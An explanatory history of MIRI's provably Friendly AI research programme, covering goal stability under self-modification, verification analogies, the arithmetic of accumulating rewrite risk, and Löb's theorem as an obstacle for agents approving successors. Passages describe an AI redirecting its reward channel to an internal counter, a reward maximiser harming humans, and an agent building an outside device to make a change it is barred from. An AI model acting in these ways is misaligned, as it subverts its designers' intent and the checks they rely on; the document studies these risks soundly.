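# The rise and decline of the provably Friendly AI research agenda

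## The Singularity Institute and the idea of a friendliness proof

Friendly AI is a very capable artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way as the system improves itself. The term comes from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. From the early 2000s, its researchers hoped to prove, before anyone ran such a system, that it would always try to act on a precisely defined good goal, whatever changes it made to its own program. Such a proof, called a friendliness proof, would assume that the hardware works. It would not guarantee good outcomes, since a system can try to do good and fail.

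### The institute and its names

The Singularity Institute listed its founders as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. They founded it to build AI, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. That September a member of a mailing list asked whether the institute would do research on the coming of machine intelligence or "exercise a belief system". Atkins (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, quoted Yudkowsky's reply: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." When the institute gained tax-exempt status in 2001, Yudkowsky's announcement in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gave its long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and rewrite itself.

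The founders were in a hurry because they thought greater intelligence would bring greater morality, as MIRI (2024) later explained in a strategy update. If that were true, the first machine smarter than people would also be more moral than people, and delay would only mean lost lives and opportunities.

The institute's turn to risk is harder to date exactly, and Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, finds the date unclear. Friendliness was a stated aim from the start. The mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and Yudkowsky published a long document called *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. But Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, wrote that the real change of mind came in late 2002, from looking back at AI proposals from 1997 and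 seeing what they would have done. By this account, Yudkowsky had already noticed the problem of Friendly AI but had not stopped, because failure had never seemed a real possibility. MIRI puts the institute's change of focus "around 2003". The institute's public wording seems to have lagged, since *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) quoted its self-description that April as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", meaning the moment when technology produces minds smarter than human ones.

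The institute stopped believing that a smarter-than-human AI would turn out well by default, and most of this fits a date of 2002 or 2003 for that change. But it had not ruled out building AI. Its 2007 mission statement still included developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" general AI, and even the 2013 version, which Timelines Wiki reproduces, kept a clause about building a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary", with "humane, stable goals".

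In December 2012 a separate organisation, Singularity University, bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013. The institute had also heard from researchers that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name.

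### Agents, goals and self-modification

Most of the institute's mathematics concerns idealised agents. The usual way to describe what such an agent wants is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. The agent picks the action for which this number is highest on average, weighting each outcome by its probability.

Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 for a parcel that arrives on time, 4 for a late one and 0 for a broken one. A fast road gives a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of breakage, which averages to 7. A slow road gives a 20% chance of arriving on time and an 80% chance of arriving late, which averages to 5.2, so the robot takes the fast road. If its makers change the score for breakage from 0 to −10, the fast road's average drops to 4 and the robot takes the slow one, though it is no more skilled than before. A very skilled agent with the wrong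 scores would therefore be very effective at bringing about the wrong outcome.

Burden points out that people are often irrational and do not obviously maximise any utility function, so human-level intelligence cannot require doing so. This leaves open whether highly intelligent machines would come to resemble utility maximisers. A theorem about utility maximisers applies to a machine only to the extent that the machine maximises a utility function.

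Self-modification is when an AI rewrites its own program or builds a successor. It matters because of an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, so long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

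How fast an AI would improve itself is disputed. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction published by the institute, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described two opposing pressures: each improvement makes an AI better at finding further improvements, but the easiest improvements come first. They thought several factors favoured a high speed, but conceded that the rate is hard to estimate.

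The same authors gave a reason to think an AI's goals would survive all this rewriting. Gandhi does not want to kill people. If he were offered a pill that would make him want to kill, he would probably refuse it, because he can foresee the murders that would follow and does not want them. Likewise, an agent judges a proposed change to its utility function by the function it has now, and by that measure most changes look bad. The argument requires that the AI "can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications". An agent that misjudges what a piece of new code will do could change its goals by mistake. Much of the later research focused on this requirement.

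### What it means to prove something about a program

Sorting a list of numbers is a good example for showing how proofs about programs work. *Insertion Sort, Correctly* (2024) describes insertion sort, one of the simplest methods, as roughly how people sort a hand of cards, taking one card at a time and slotting it into place among the cards already in order. Given 5, 2, 9, 1, the program starts with 5 and inserts the other numbers in turn, so the sorted part grows from (5) to (2, 5) to (2, 5, 9) to (1, 2, 5, 9).

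One can test such a program by running it on some lists and checking the results, but each test covers only one list. Twenty different numbers can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion orders. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 77 years to get through them all, and longer lists would take even longer. A proof covers lists of every length because it is derived from the program's text, without running it.

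To prove that a sorting program is correct, one first needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. A first attempt might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof that it does would contain no error, even though the program doesn't sort anything. The *Sort* chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations* therefore also requires the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning the same items rearranged.

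The proof usually uses an invariant, a property that stays true through every step. For insertion sort, the invariant is that the cards handled so far are in order. A single card is always in order. If the cards so far are in order and the program inserts the next one properly, they are still in order. Checking the start and one typical step is therefore enough to prove that the cards will be in order after the last one is inserted, however many there are.

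Stating an invariant exactly can take some care. Filliâtre observes in *Insertion sort (arrays)* that while the program is shifting items to make room, the array is briefly not a rearrangement of the original, because one item is missing and another appears twice. The proof needs the subtler property that putting the missing item back would make the array a rearrangement.

Experienced programmers get invariants wrong too. TimSort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, later became the standard sorting routine in Java and on Android phones, and it runs on billions of devices. It finds stretches of a list that are already in order, called runs, and records their lengths while it merges them. Its designers relied on the invariant that each run is longer than the next two combined. Under this rule, lengths grow so quickly that a few dozen runs would cover an enormous list, so the programmers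 set aside only a small space for the record. To maintain the rule, the program checked the last three runs whenever it added a new one.

Checking only the last three runs is not enough. Suppose the record reads 120, 80, 25, 20, which obeys the rule, and a run of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the 25 with the 20, leaving 120, 80, 45, 30. The last three pass, because 80 is more than 45 + 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, which breaks the rule, and the program doesn't check that far back. De Gouw and de Boer report that their group discovered the flaw in 2013 while trying and failing to prove TimSort correct. They then built a list that breaks the rule often enough to overflow the record and crash the program. Checking the last four runs fixes the problem. The proof for the repaired version took more than two million inference steps, with thousands done by hand.

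Even then, *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) notes, the group had proved only that the repaired TimSort never makes this out-of-bounds error, not that it sorts. By contrast, Schmitt and Ulbrich, in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, proved that another of Java's sorting routines is correct even though an invariant written in its source code is false.

A friendliness proof would have the same structure on a much larger scale. The steps are the AI's changes to itself, and the invariant is that the system still tries to achieve the original goal. The proof would show that the first version has this property, and that any version with the property only makes changes that preserve it. It would follow that every later version has it too, including versions that no human could understand. The specification would have to define the goal and what counts as trying to achieve it.

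### Deep Blue and Kasparov

The institute used chess to illustrate what such a proof could and could not establish. Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that nobody could have learned that it would win just by inspecting it, but someone who examined the program might find that it "searches the game tree for winning positions rather than losing ones". The game tree is the branching set of moves and replies that could follow from a position.

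The result of a chess match against Kasparov depends on his moves, which the program doesn't contain. It does contain the criteria it uses to choose its own moves, and a reader can find them there. The authors concluded more generally that nobody can guarantee how an agent's dealings with the world will end, but that people "may be able to" guarantee what the agent is trying to do, given what it knows. They thought such strong guarantees might extend to how the agent rewrites itself, because a computer chip, unlike the outside world, is almost perfectly deterministic, and the same code on the same data gives the same result. An agent whose tactic fails in the outside world can revise its picture of the world and try again, but a bad change to its own goals may leave it with no wish to correct the mistake.

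A friendliness proof would resemble a proof that Deep Blue always plays to win, which would not guarantee that it wins. An AI proven to have a friendly aim could still fail because it acted on false information or met an opponent or accident it could not handle.

Chess is an easier case, though, because its rules define winning completely, while nobody has an equally exact definition of what is good for humanity. The same 2010 text calls human values "extremely complicated" and suggests that an AI might have to learn them by studying people. Deep Blue also did not rewrite itself, and programmers had written its search procedure by hand, so people could inspect it.

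### Programs written by hand and trained networks

In a program written by hand, a person has chosen each instruction, so someone who wants to know why insertion sort moves an item can point to the line that compares two numbers. For a trained network, engineers choose the general layout, a large web of simple arithmetic units, and write a training procedure. The network's behaviour then depends on numbers, billions of them in large systems, that set how strongly one unit affects another. The procedure runs the network on examples, measures its error with a score called the loss, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the loss. A language model, for instance, learns in this way to predict the next word of a text. Burden dates the rise of such networks to 2012, when better hardware allowed researchers to use a decades-old technique on a much larger scale. The finished network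 is still a program that a computer executes step by step, and every number in it can be inspected, but no person chose those numbers one by one, and none is labelled with its purpose. If a trained network plays chess, its code may contain no line that specifies a search for winning positions.

### Outline of events

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but by about 2003 its focus had moved to making such a system safe. It published the Deep Blue comparison in 2010 and held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012, the year trained networks began their rise. According to MIRI's own history, it focused its research on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018. It added a more engineering-heavy line of work in 2017, but in December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this newer work had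 "largely failed". During 2023 the institute turned to policy and public communication, which MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* called its new top priority, though it still supported some technical research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI.

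## What the founding texts proposed to prove, and why

The word "Friendly" came before the idea of a proof. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI by its conduct, as AI that benefits people and does not harm them once it is advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The definition covered systems far beyond human ability, so a designer could not rely on limited intelligence or false beliefs to keep the AI safe. Yudkowsky expected both safeguards to fail in the long run.

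That definition didn't require a theorem or specify how the machine should work inside. Most of the document, though, proposes a "goal architecture", the machinery by which an AI holds, interprets and revises its goals. An invented dispute about traffic illustrates what this machinery had to do. Two parties on some planet fight over whether cars should drive on the left or on the right. Both want fewer accidents, and they disagree only about which side produces fewer. An AI with "drive on the right" built in would keep to the right whatever the accident figures showed, while an AI with the goal of reducing accidents would check the figures and choose a side, without needing instructions for every situation.

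Yudkowsky wanted a perfect Friendly AI to do the right thing even if one programmer had described it wrongly, and a "truly perfect" one to do so even if all of them had. Such an AI has to allow that its instructions may be mistaken. Several parts of the architecture were meant for this, including "layered mistake detection", "external reference semantics" (the AI treats its written goals as imperfect evidence of what the goals should be) and "causal validity semantics" (the AI can look for faults in the process that produced it).

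Yudkowsky drew a rule from his change of mind in late 2002, which he stated in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He would no longer accept a clever argument that going ahead was the best available bet. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, objected in the comments that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and would also finish too late. But for someone who accepted the rule, sensible design features were not enough without a way of knowing that they worked.

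### Friendliness as an invariant

*Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky 2005), a mailing-list post of 21 January, described what such knowledge would look like. In the post, a model is "technical" if it puts almost all of its probability on a tiny part of what could happen. A forecast that 4 to 5 millimetres of rain will fall tomorrow between noon and one is technical, unlike a forecast that it will rain this year. To be assured of Friendliness, the designers would need an accurate model of the AI that puts essentially all of its probability on Friendly outcomes, given the starting code, the starting data and chips that work as described. They would write this model out explicitly and have the AI verify its own code.

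Friendliness then came to mean "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys", where an optimiser is a system that steers the world towards some target. The 2001 definition had started from behaviour that people would call friendly and did not specify the mechanism that would produce it. The new definition starts from a property of the program, so whether people would like the resulting behaviour depends on which property the designers choose.

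The post gives an example of a bad choice. AIXI, devised by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that acts to get as much reward as possible through a reward channel. Suppose someone built a practical, self-improving version that provably keeps the invariant "maximise the reward channel", where the channel is a big green button attached to the machine. The AI might change what "reward channel" refers to, from the button to an easily increased counter inside the machine. If the counter still fits the formal definition, the proof remains valid, but, as Yudkowsky wrote, "you would have proved something unhelpful."

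The post also considers what happens if the AI leaves the definition alone and the system works as Hutter specified. The AI would then rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward at its maximum, with no regard for anything else, including human lives. A more careful definition of "reward channel" might prevent the trick with the counter, but it would not prevent this outcome, because the AI would be pursuing exactly the goal its designers wrote down, and that goal was a bad one.

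The post ends by dividing the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants for which it is possible to prove that a self-improving optimiser stays within them.
2. Given one of these invariants, design an optimiser that proves it will follow it. The proof may depend on an assumption, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers.
3. Find a formal procedure for translating a human intention into an invariant, and for verifying the translation.
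4. Intend something good.

Pure mathematics could settle at most the first two problems, and the later theorems about tiling agents belong to those two. For the third, the post's example of an intention is to carry out "the collective volition of humankind", an early form of Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. The third problem also constrains the first, because a class of provable invariants is useless if none of them can express what people mean. The post describes the fourth problem in three words and proposes no method for solving it.

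Yudkowsky said he was still working on the third problem. He disliked the obvious approach, in which a programmer writes down an invariant in the "uncomputed hope that my keystrokes match my dreams". He wanted the AI to examine the whole chain of causes that led to it, including its programmers and their fallible reasoning, and report anything a human would call a mistake. This self-suspicion carries over from the 2001 architecture. The post sets a tentative target of "say, 90% probability" for the check on the programmers' intentions, rather than the near-certainty available for transistors. Taken at face value, that figure leaves a one in ten chance that an AI with a flawless proof would pursue something its makers had not meant. So even in 2005, the near-certainty applied only to the step from invariant to code, and the standard for the step from intention to invariant was much lower.

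### What "try to be Friendly" has to cover

The January post still described assurance in terms of outcomes. Yudkowsky's essay *Knowability of FAI* proposes a narrower theorem, which would state that if the transistors in a particular chip behave as they should, the AI running on that chip "will always try to be Friendly". The theorem is about the AI's search for actions, which happens inside the chip, so it cannot rule out a burst of cosmic rays overwriting the program.

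Proving this is more ambitious than it may sound, because it requires defining "try to be Friendly". According to the essay, the definition must include how the AI learns a model of reality from experience, picks out the things in that model that matter to its goal, and chooses between actions.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI that tries, to the best of its knowledge, to get little old ladies to the other side of the street. Suppose its designers proved a theorem stating only that the AI picks the action most likely to get whatever its model labels "old lady" across. The theorem would still hold if the AI learned badly and left a woman in a wheelchair at the kerb because its model did not include her. It would also hold if the AI learned well but attached the label to grey coats, and so took coats across the street.

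Self-improvement makes the labelling harder. A smarter successor may replace its model of the street as people and cars with one made of particles and forces, in which nothing carries the old label. The definition would then have to include a way to find an old lady among the particles, or the invariant would lose its meaning when the AI got smarter. A proof about what an AI is trying to do therefore needs an account of decision-making, as well as exact accounts of learning and meaning, which people usually leave informal.

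### The comparison with computer chips

Yudkowsky made a longer case for proof in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) responds to the common reaction that Friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint. He replies, as in the Gandhi story, that an AI that can change its goals need not want to.

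A more technical worry, from computer science, is that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program computes, not even whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Yet engineers make chips that multiply reliably by choosing designs they can understand. Similarly, a civil engineer does not have to judge every possible structure, only to design one bridge that will certainly carry 30 tons, with a safety margin. On this view, the builders of an AI would have to choose a design that they could prove things about. The chapter describes one path to catastrophe in which researchers instead pile up algorithms that work, without deeply understanding how the combined system works, and believe anyway that it will be friendly.

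Even an AI that wants to keep its goals could damage them by accident while rewriting itself. To address this risk, Yudkowsky drew on how engineers verify a chip with 155 million transistors, which they cannot patch after selling it. The engineer chooses each lemma, a smaller claim on the way to the final one, and a complex program called a theorem prover searches for a formal proof of it. Without this guidance, the prover would have too many possible proofs to search. A simple program called a verifier then checks every step, because people overlook errors in long proofs. This check should also prevent a bug in the prover from letting a false proof through.

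The chapter suggests that an AI might combine the two abilities when modifying its own code, inventing large changes as a human mathematician would and checking them as a verifier does. Yudkowsky presents this as "one way" an AI might keep its goals knowably stable through many self-modifications. He adds that the chapter will not explore the idea in detail, and it offers an analogy and a direction for research without a design for such an AI.

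### Why small risks might add up

The analogy matters because of the number of rewrites. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that an AI might have to make a million code changes in a row without any of them being catastrophic. To see why this is hard, suppose each rewrite has an independent probability *p* of ruining the AI's goals, and that nothing can restore them afterwards. The goals then survive *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

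For *p* = 10⁻⁶ and a million rewrites, this comes to about 0.37, so the AI is more likely than not to lose its goals even though each rewrite has only a one-in-a-million chance of changing them. For a billion rewrites, the chance that the goals survive is practically zero, less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

| Chance that one rewrite ruins the goals | Survival after 1,000 rewrites | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
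|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99.999999% | 99.999% | 99% |

Testing can hardly establish figures like those in the bottom row. A failure that happens once in 100 billion rewrites would take, on average, about 100 billion trials to observe, and the trials would have to resemble the rewrites a much more capable AI would later make.

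Yudkowsky explained why proof offers a different kind of reliability in a September 2005 message that MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* reproduces. Proofs are not certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent. But if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because "there are no independent sources of failure." If the AI proves each rewrite safe from the same axioms and with the same verifier, the rewrites can go wrong only if something they all share is faulty. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms or the verifier are faulty, the total risk stays at 1% however many rewrites follow.

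This applies only to machine-checked proofs. *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* describes mathematical proofs as "empirically unreliable", and Yudkowsky's chapter agrees about the informal proofs that mathematicians write for each other, in which someone occasionally finds a flaw years later. Hardware faults would also remain. The January 2005 post's solution was for designers to estimate the transistors' error rate and make sure that a single flipped bit could not destroy the system.

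### How far the argument holds

The table assumes that every rewrite is equally risky and that failures are independent and permanent. All three assumptions are open to doubt.

The risk need not stay the same from one rewrite to the next. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems will take great care in modifying themselves, because a wrong change to their goals would be a disaster by their current standards. A more capable AI may also be better at modifying itself safely. If the first rewrite carried a 1% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the goals would survive any number of rewrites with a probability of about 98%. If the risk fell more slowly, so that the hundredth rewrite was a hundred times safer than the first, the thousandth a thousand times safer, and so on, the chance of survival would be about 87% after a million rewrites and 81% after a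 billion. The risk could also rise, since later rewrites might be larger and stranger than earlier ones. Nobody has measured how the risk changes for a self-improving AI of the kind the institute had in mind, so the formula with a constant *p* is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

Failures need not be permanent either. An AI could keep copies of its original goals, compare each new version with them and undo a bad change. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) treats digital error correction and redundancy as ways to preserve even complex goals. Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, and two independent checks each miss one bad rewrite in a thousand. The risk per rewrite then falls to one in a trillion, and the goals have a 99.9% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, without any proof of safety. But the checks are not independent if they rely on the same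 misunderstanding. Error correction is also much better suited to preserving the text of a goal than to preserving how a rewritten system interprets it.

Every step also shares any mistake in the original specification. If the chance of such a mistake is *s*, the chance of ending up with an AI that has the intended goal is (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *s* = 0.2, *p* = 10⁻⁶ and a million rewrites, this is about 0.29. Perfect proofs would remove the second factor and raise the figure to 0.8, but no proof that the AI meets its specification could raise it higher. With *s* = 0.9, even perfect proofs would leave only a 10% chance.

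Yudkowsky's chapter distinguishes two ways to get a specification wrong. In a technical failure, the code does not work the way its programmers think it does. For example, an AI whose goal comes from a network trained to recognise smiling faces might one day fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. In a philosophical failure, the programmers build what they wanted, but it was the wrong thing to want. A proof of goal stability would preserve either mistake each time the AI rewrote its own code, and more reliably than a less rigorous method would. An AI whose goals drifted might lose a bad goal, though there is little reason to expect it to end up with a good one.

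Requiring proof also has a drawback, which the cryptographer Wei Dai raised on the same mailing list eight months after Yudkowsky's post. In *mathematical reasoning*, Dai (2005) considered designs such as the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The first version of such a machine inevitably acts as if certain unproved mathematical conjectures were true or false. If the machine cannot prove that a wrong assumption is wrong, it cannot prove that dropping the assumption would help, so the assumption stays. Cryptographers, by contrast, use ciphers that nobody has proved hard to break, because they have good informal reasons to trust them. Dai doubted that even a powerful AI could settle every conjecture that matters in practice, since some natural mathematical questions may have no answer in the usual axioms.

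The remaining argument is still substantial. A system that rewrites itself very many times needs some way to stop small risks from accumulating, and proof would be an unusually strong one. But the arithmetic does not show that proof is the only way, and it has no bearing on whether anyone can write the right specification.

### Did the institute promise "provably friendly" AI?

Critics often described the programme in those words. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, later tried to reconstruct the institute's case for alarm, having found no clear statement of it. In Ben Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea*, the argument begins with someone building an advanced AI "without a provably Friendly architecture". *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise discusses whether pursuing "a provably-friendly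 AGI" could be right even if it were very unlikely to succeed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, responded in October 2013 in the post that reproduces the message about independent failures. He wrote that staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people so often took them to mean a 100% guarantee, and that he had found no example of Yudkowsky using that phrase. A year later, he added several close variants that a reader had pointed out. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI", without explaining the phrase, and of a Friendly AI "that (provably correctly) self-improves". That December he called for a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and said he could see no other way to aim narrowly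 enough to create a Friendly AI.

So the critics did not invent the association, since "provably correct Friendly AI" is easy to confuse with "provably Friendly AI". But in the passages that explain the term, "provably" describes the rewrites. None of those passages offers a proof that the AI will be good for the world, and the 2005 post had warned that a system could satisfy its theorem and still be useless or deadly.

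Muehlhauser compared the phrase with "provably secure" in cryptography, which misleads people in a similar way. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that any attacker who could decrypt messages in his encryption system could also factor a certain large number (find the smaller numbers that multiply to give it). Cryptographers assume that this is too hard for large enough numbers, but they have not proved it. The formal requirements can also leave out some kinds of attack. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that Rabin's system was much easier to break if an attacker could trick a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Other attackers have learned secrets from a computer's error messages or power consumption, which security proofs usually ignore. Some proofs are also wrong. In 2009 researchers broke a "provably secure" digital signature scheme whose four-page proof, published two years earlier,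 contained an error that nobody had noticed.

MIRI likewise concluded that nobody can be completely certain that a formal specification of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning contains no errors. Muehlhauser thought friendliness would be much harder to specify than security because it involves "a heavy dose of philosophy", at which humans are notoriously bad. MIRI also did not expect to verify a whole AI. A note to the post suggests that builders of an early system might design only its top control layer in a way that lets them prove things about it.

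The 2013 post rejected the phrase and the guarantee it seemed to promise, but it urged more of the mathematical research that the institute had begun to concentrate on that year. It was as firm about the need for proof as anything Yudkowsky had written: an AI that its makers had proved correct "might work", and one they had not proved correct "definitely won't work". The first claim fits everything the founding texts had conceded about specifications. The second is much stronger than the argument about accumulating failures can support, since an AI's goals might also stay intact through error correction, or because the risks fall as the AI improves.

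## Theorems about agents that must trust their successors

The first two problems on Yudkowsky's 2005 list were to find invariants that a self-improving system can provably keep, and to design a system that proves it will keep one. The institute's best-known mathematics addresses one part of these problems: how an agent that acts only on proofs can approve a successor that does the same. A 1955 theorem of mathematical logic makes this approval hard, even though the successor is just as cautious. The same difficulty appears in an older design for a machine that rewrites itself.

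### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that may rewrite any part of its source code at each step, but only after proving that the rewrite will benefit its future expected utility. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its program, its utility function and what it knows about its surroundings. One part of the program deals with the outside world while another searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself once it finds a proof that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search.

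Some rewrites are easy to justify, such as replacing a sorting routine with a faster one that gives the same output, because the proof only has to compare the two routines. Replacing the proof searcher is harder because the machine will use the new searcher to make further rewrites. To prove that the switch is worthwhile, the old machine must prove that those later rewrites will be good, and it can rely only on the fact that the new machine will have proved them good. It therefore has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that a proof of it exists. Mathematicians do this routinely, but a machine reasoning inside a single formal theory mostly cannot.

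### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a list of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions. If T includes ordinary arithmetic, it can express statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols, which can be encoded as a number. □φ means "T has a proof of φ". The Gödel machine needs □φ → φ, or "if T has a proof of φ, then φ is true".

Martin Löb found out when T can prove such a statement while answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin, as Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, recounts. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T has a proof of φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ itself. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

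if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

If T cannot prove a statement, it also cannot prove that a proof of that statement in T would be correct. This is surprising because the second claim seems harmless, since it leaves open whether such a proof exists.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. Gödel's methods supply a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T has a proof of L, then φ", or L ↔ (□L → φ).
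2. If T had a proof of L, it would also have a proof of □L → φ, by the definition of L. It would have a proof of □L as well, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation that T can carry out. Putting the two together would give a proof of φ. This argument is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves □L → □φ.
3. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so it proves □L → φ.
4. That is what L says, so T proves L.
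5. Since T proves L, it also proves □L.
6. Steps 3 and 5 together give φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". T can refute 0 = 1, so □φ → φ is equivalent in T to "T has no proof of 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent theory that includes arithmetic therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

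### From the theorem to the Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, released as a draft in 2013. A tiling agent is an idealised agent that approves building successors with the same goals and way of deciding, so that one agent follows another like tiles on a floor. In his announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky credited the institute's workshops of November 2012 and April 2013 with refining the work.

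Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam, and its goal G is that the valley below never floods. It takes an action *b*, such as opening gate 3 halfway, only if the theory T proves that *b* achieves G, written *b* → G. The agent is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory.

1. The parent reads the successor's program and verifies that it carries out an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves G.
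2. So the parent can prove that, for every action *b*, if the successor does *b*, then □(*b* → G).
3. Building the successor is itself an action, so the parent must prove that it achieves G. For this it needs to know that whatever the successor does will in fact achieve G, which is *b* → G without the box.
4. To get from line 2 to line 3, it needs □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G) for every action the successor might take.
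5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular *b* only if it proves *b* → G outright. Opening every gate at once during a storm is an action that T will not prove safe, if T's axioms are true. So T cannot prove line 4 for all actions.

The parent therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The problem does not come from bugs or bad intentions in the successor, because the parent has read and understood the successor's program.

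The mathematician Nik Weaver gives an even simpler case in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013). A machine builds an assistant whose only job is to prove theorems in the machine's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the theory, but it can conclude only that A is provable. To conclude A, it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it knows in advance that the check will succeed.

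The parent at the dam could also prove each of the successor's possible actions safe, one at a time, but then it would be doing the work it wanted a successor for. MIRI's *New report*, which announced a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls the general point the "Vingean principle": an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about them abstractly. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found it impossible to write convincing characters much smarter than he was. Fallenstein and Soares call reliable abstract reasoning of this kind "Vingean reflection."

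Several quick repairs fail. One is to give the agent a larger theory, with extra axioms stating that everything the larger theory proves, including by using these axioms, is true. By Löb's theorem, such a theory proves everything. Another is to loosen the rule for action, so that an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable. This rule makes every action acceptable, including opening all the gates in a storm, even though it seems to require that a chain of proofs end in actual safety. By the rule's definition, T proves that if an action is provably acceptable in T, then it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that the action is acceptable.

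Another repair gives the agent one rule for changing itself and another for acting on the outside world. This easily avoids the obstacle, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought the separation unsafe, because an agent barred from some change to itself might build an outside device that makes the change. Weaver suggests a stricter version, in which the second agent may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean making parts of the source code permanently unchangeable. A reader of *seeking collaborators*, a post about a later tiling agenda, preferred a similar approach that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and lets everything below it become very powerful. Such a design may well be enough for many purposes, but it rules out the unlimited self-modification for which the institute wanted a theory.

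### Successors with weaker theories

The obstacle prevents an agent only from approving successors whose theory is as strong as its own. Level 0 is the base theory T. Level 1 is T plus axioms stating that whatever level 0 proves is true. Level 2 adds the same assurance about level 1, and so on. An agent at level 1 can approve a successor at level 0 because its axioms let it conclude that whatever the successor proves is true.

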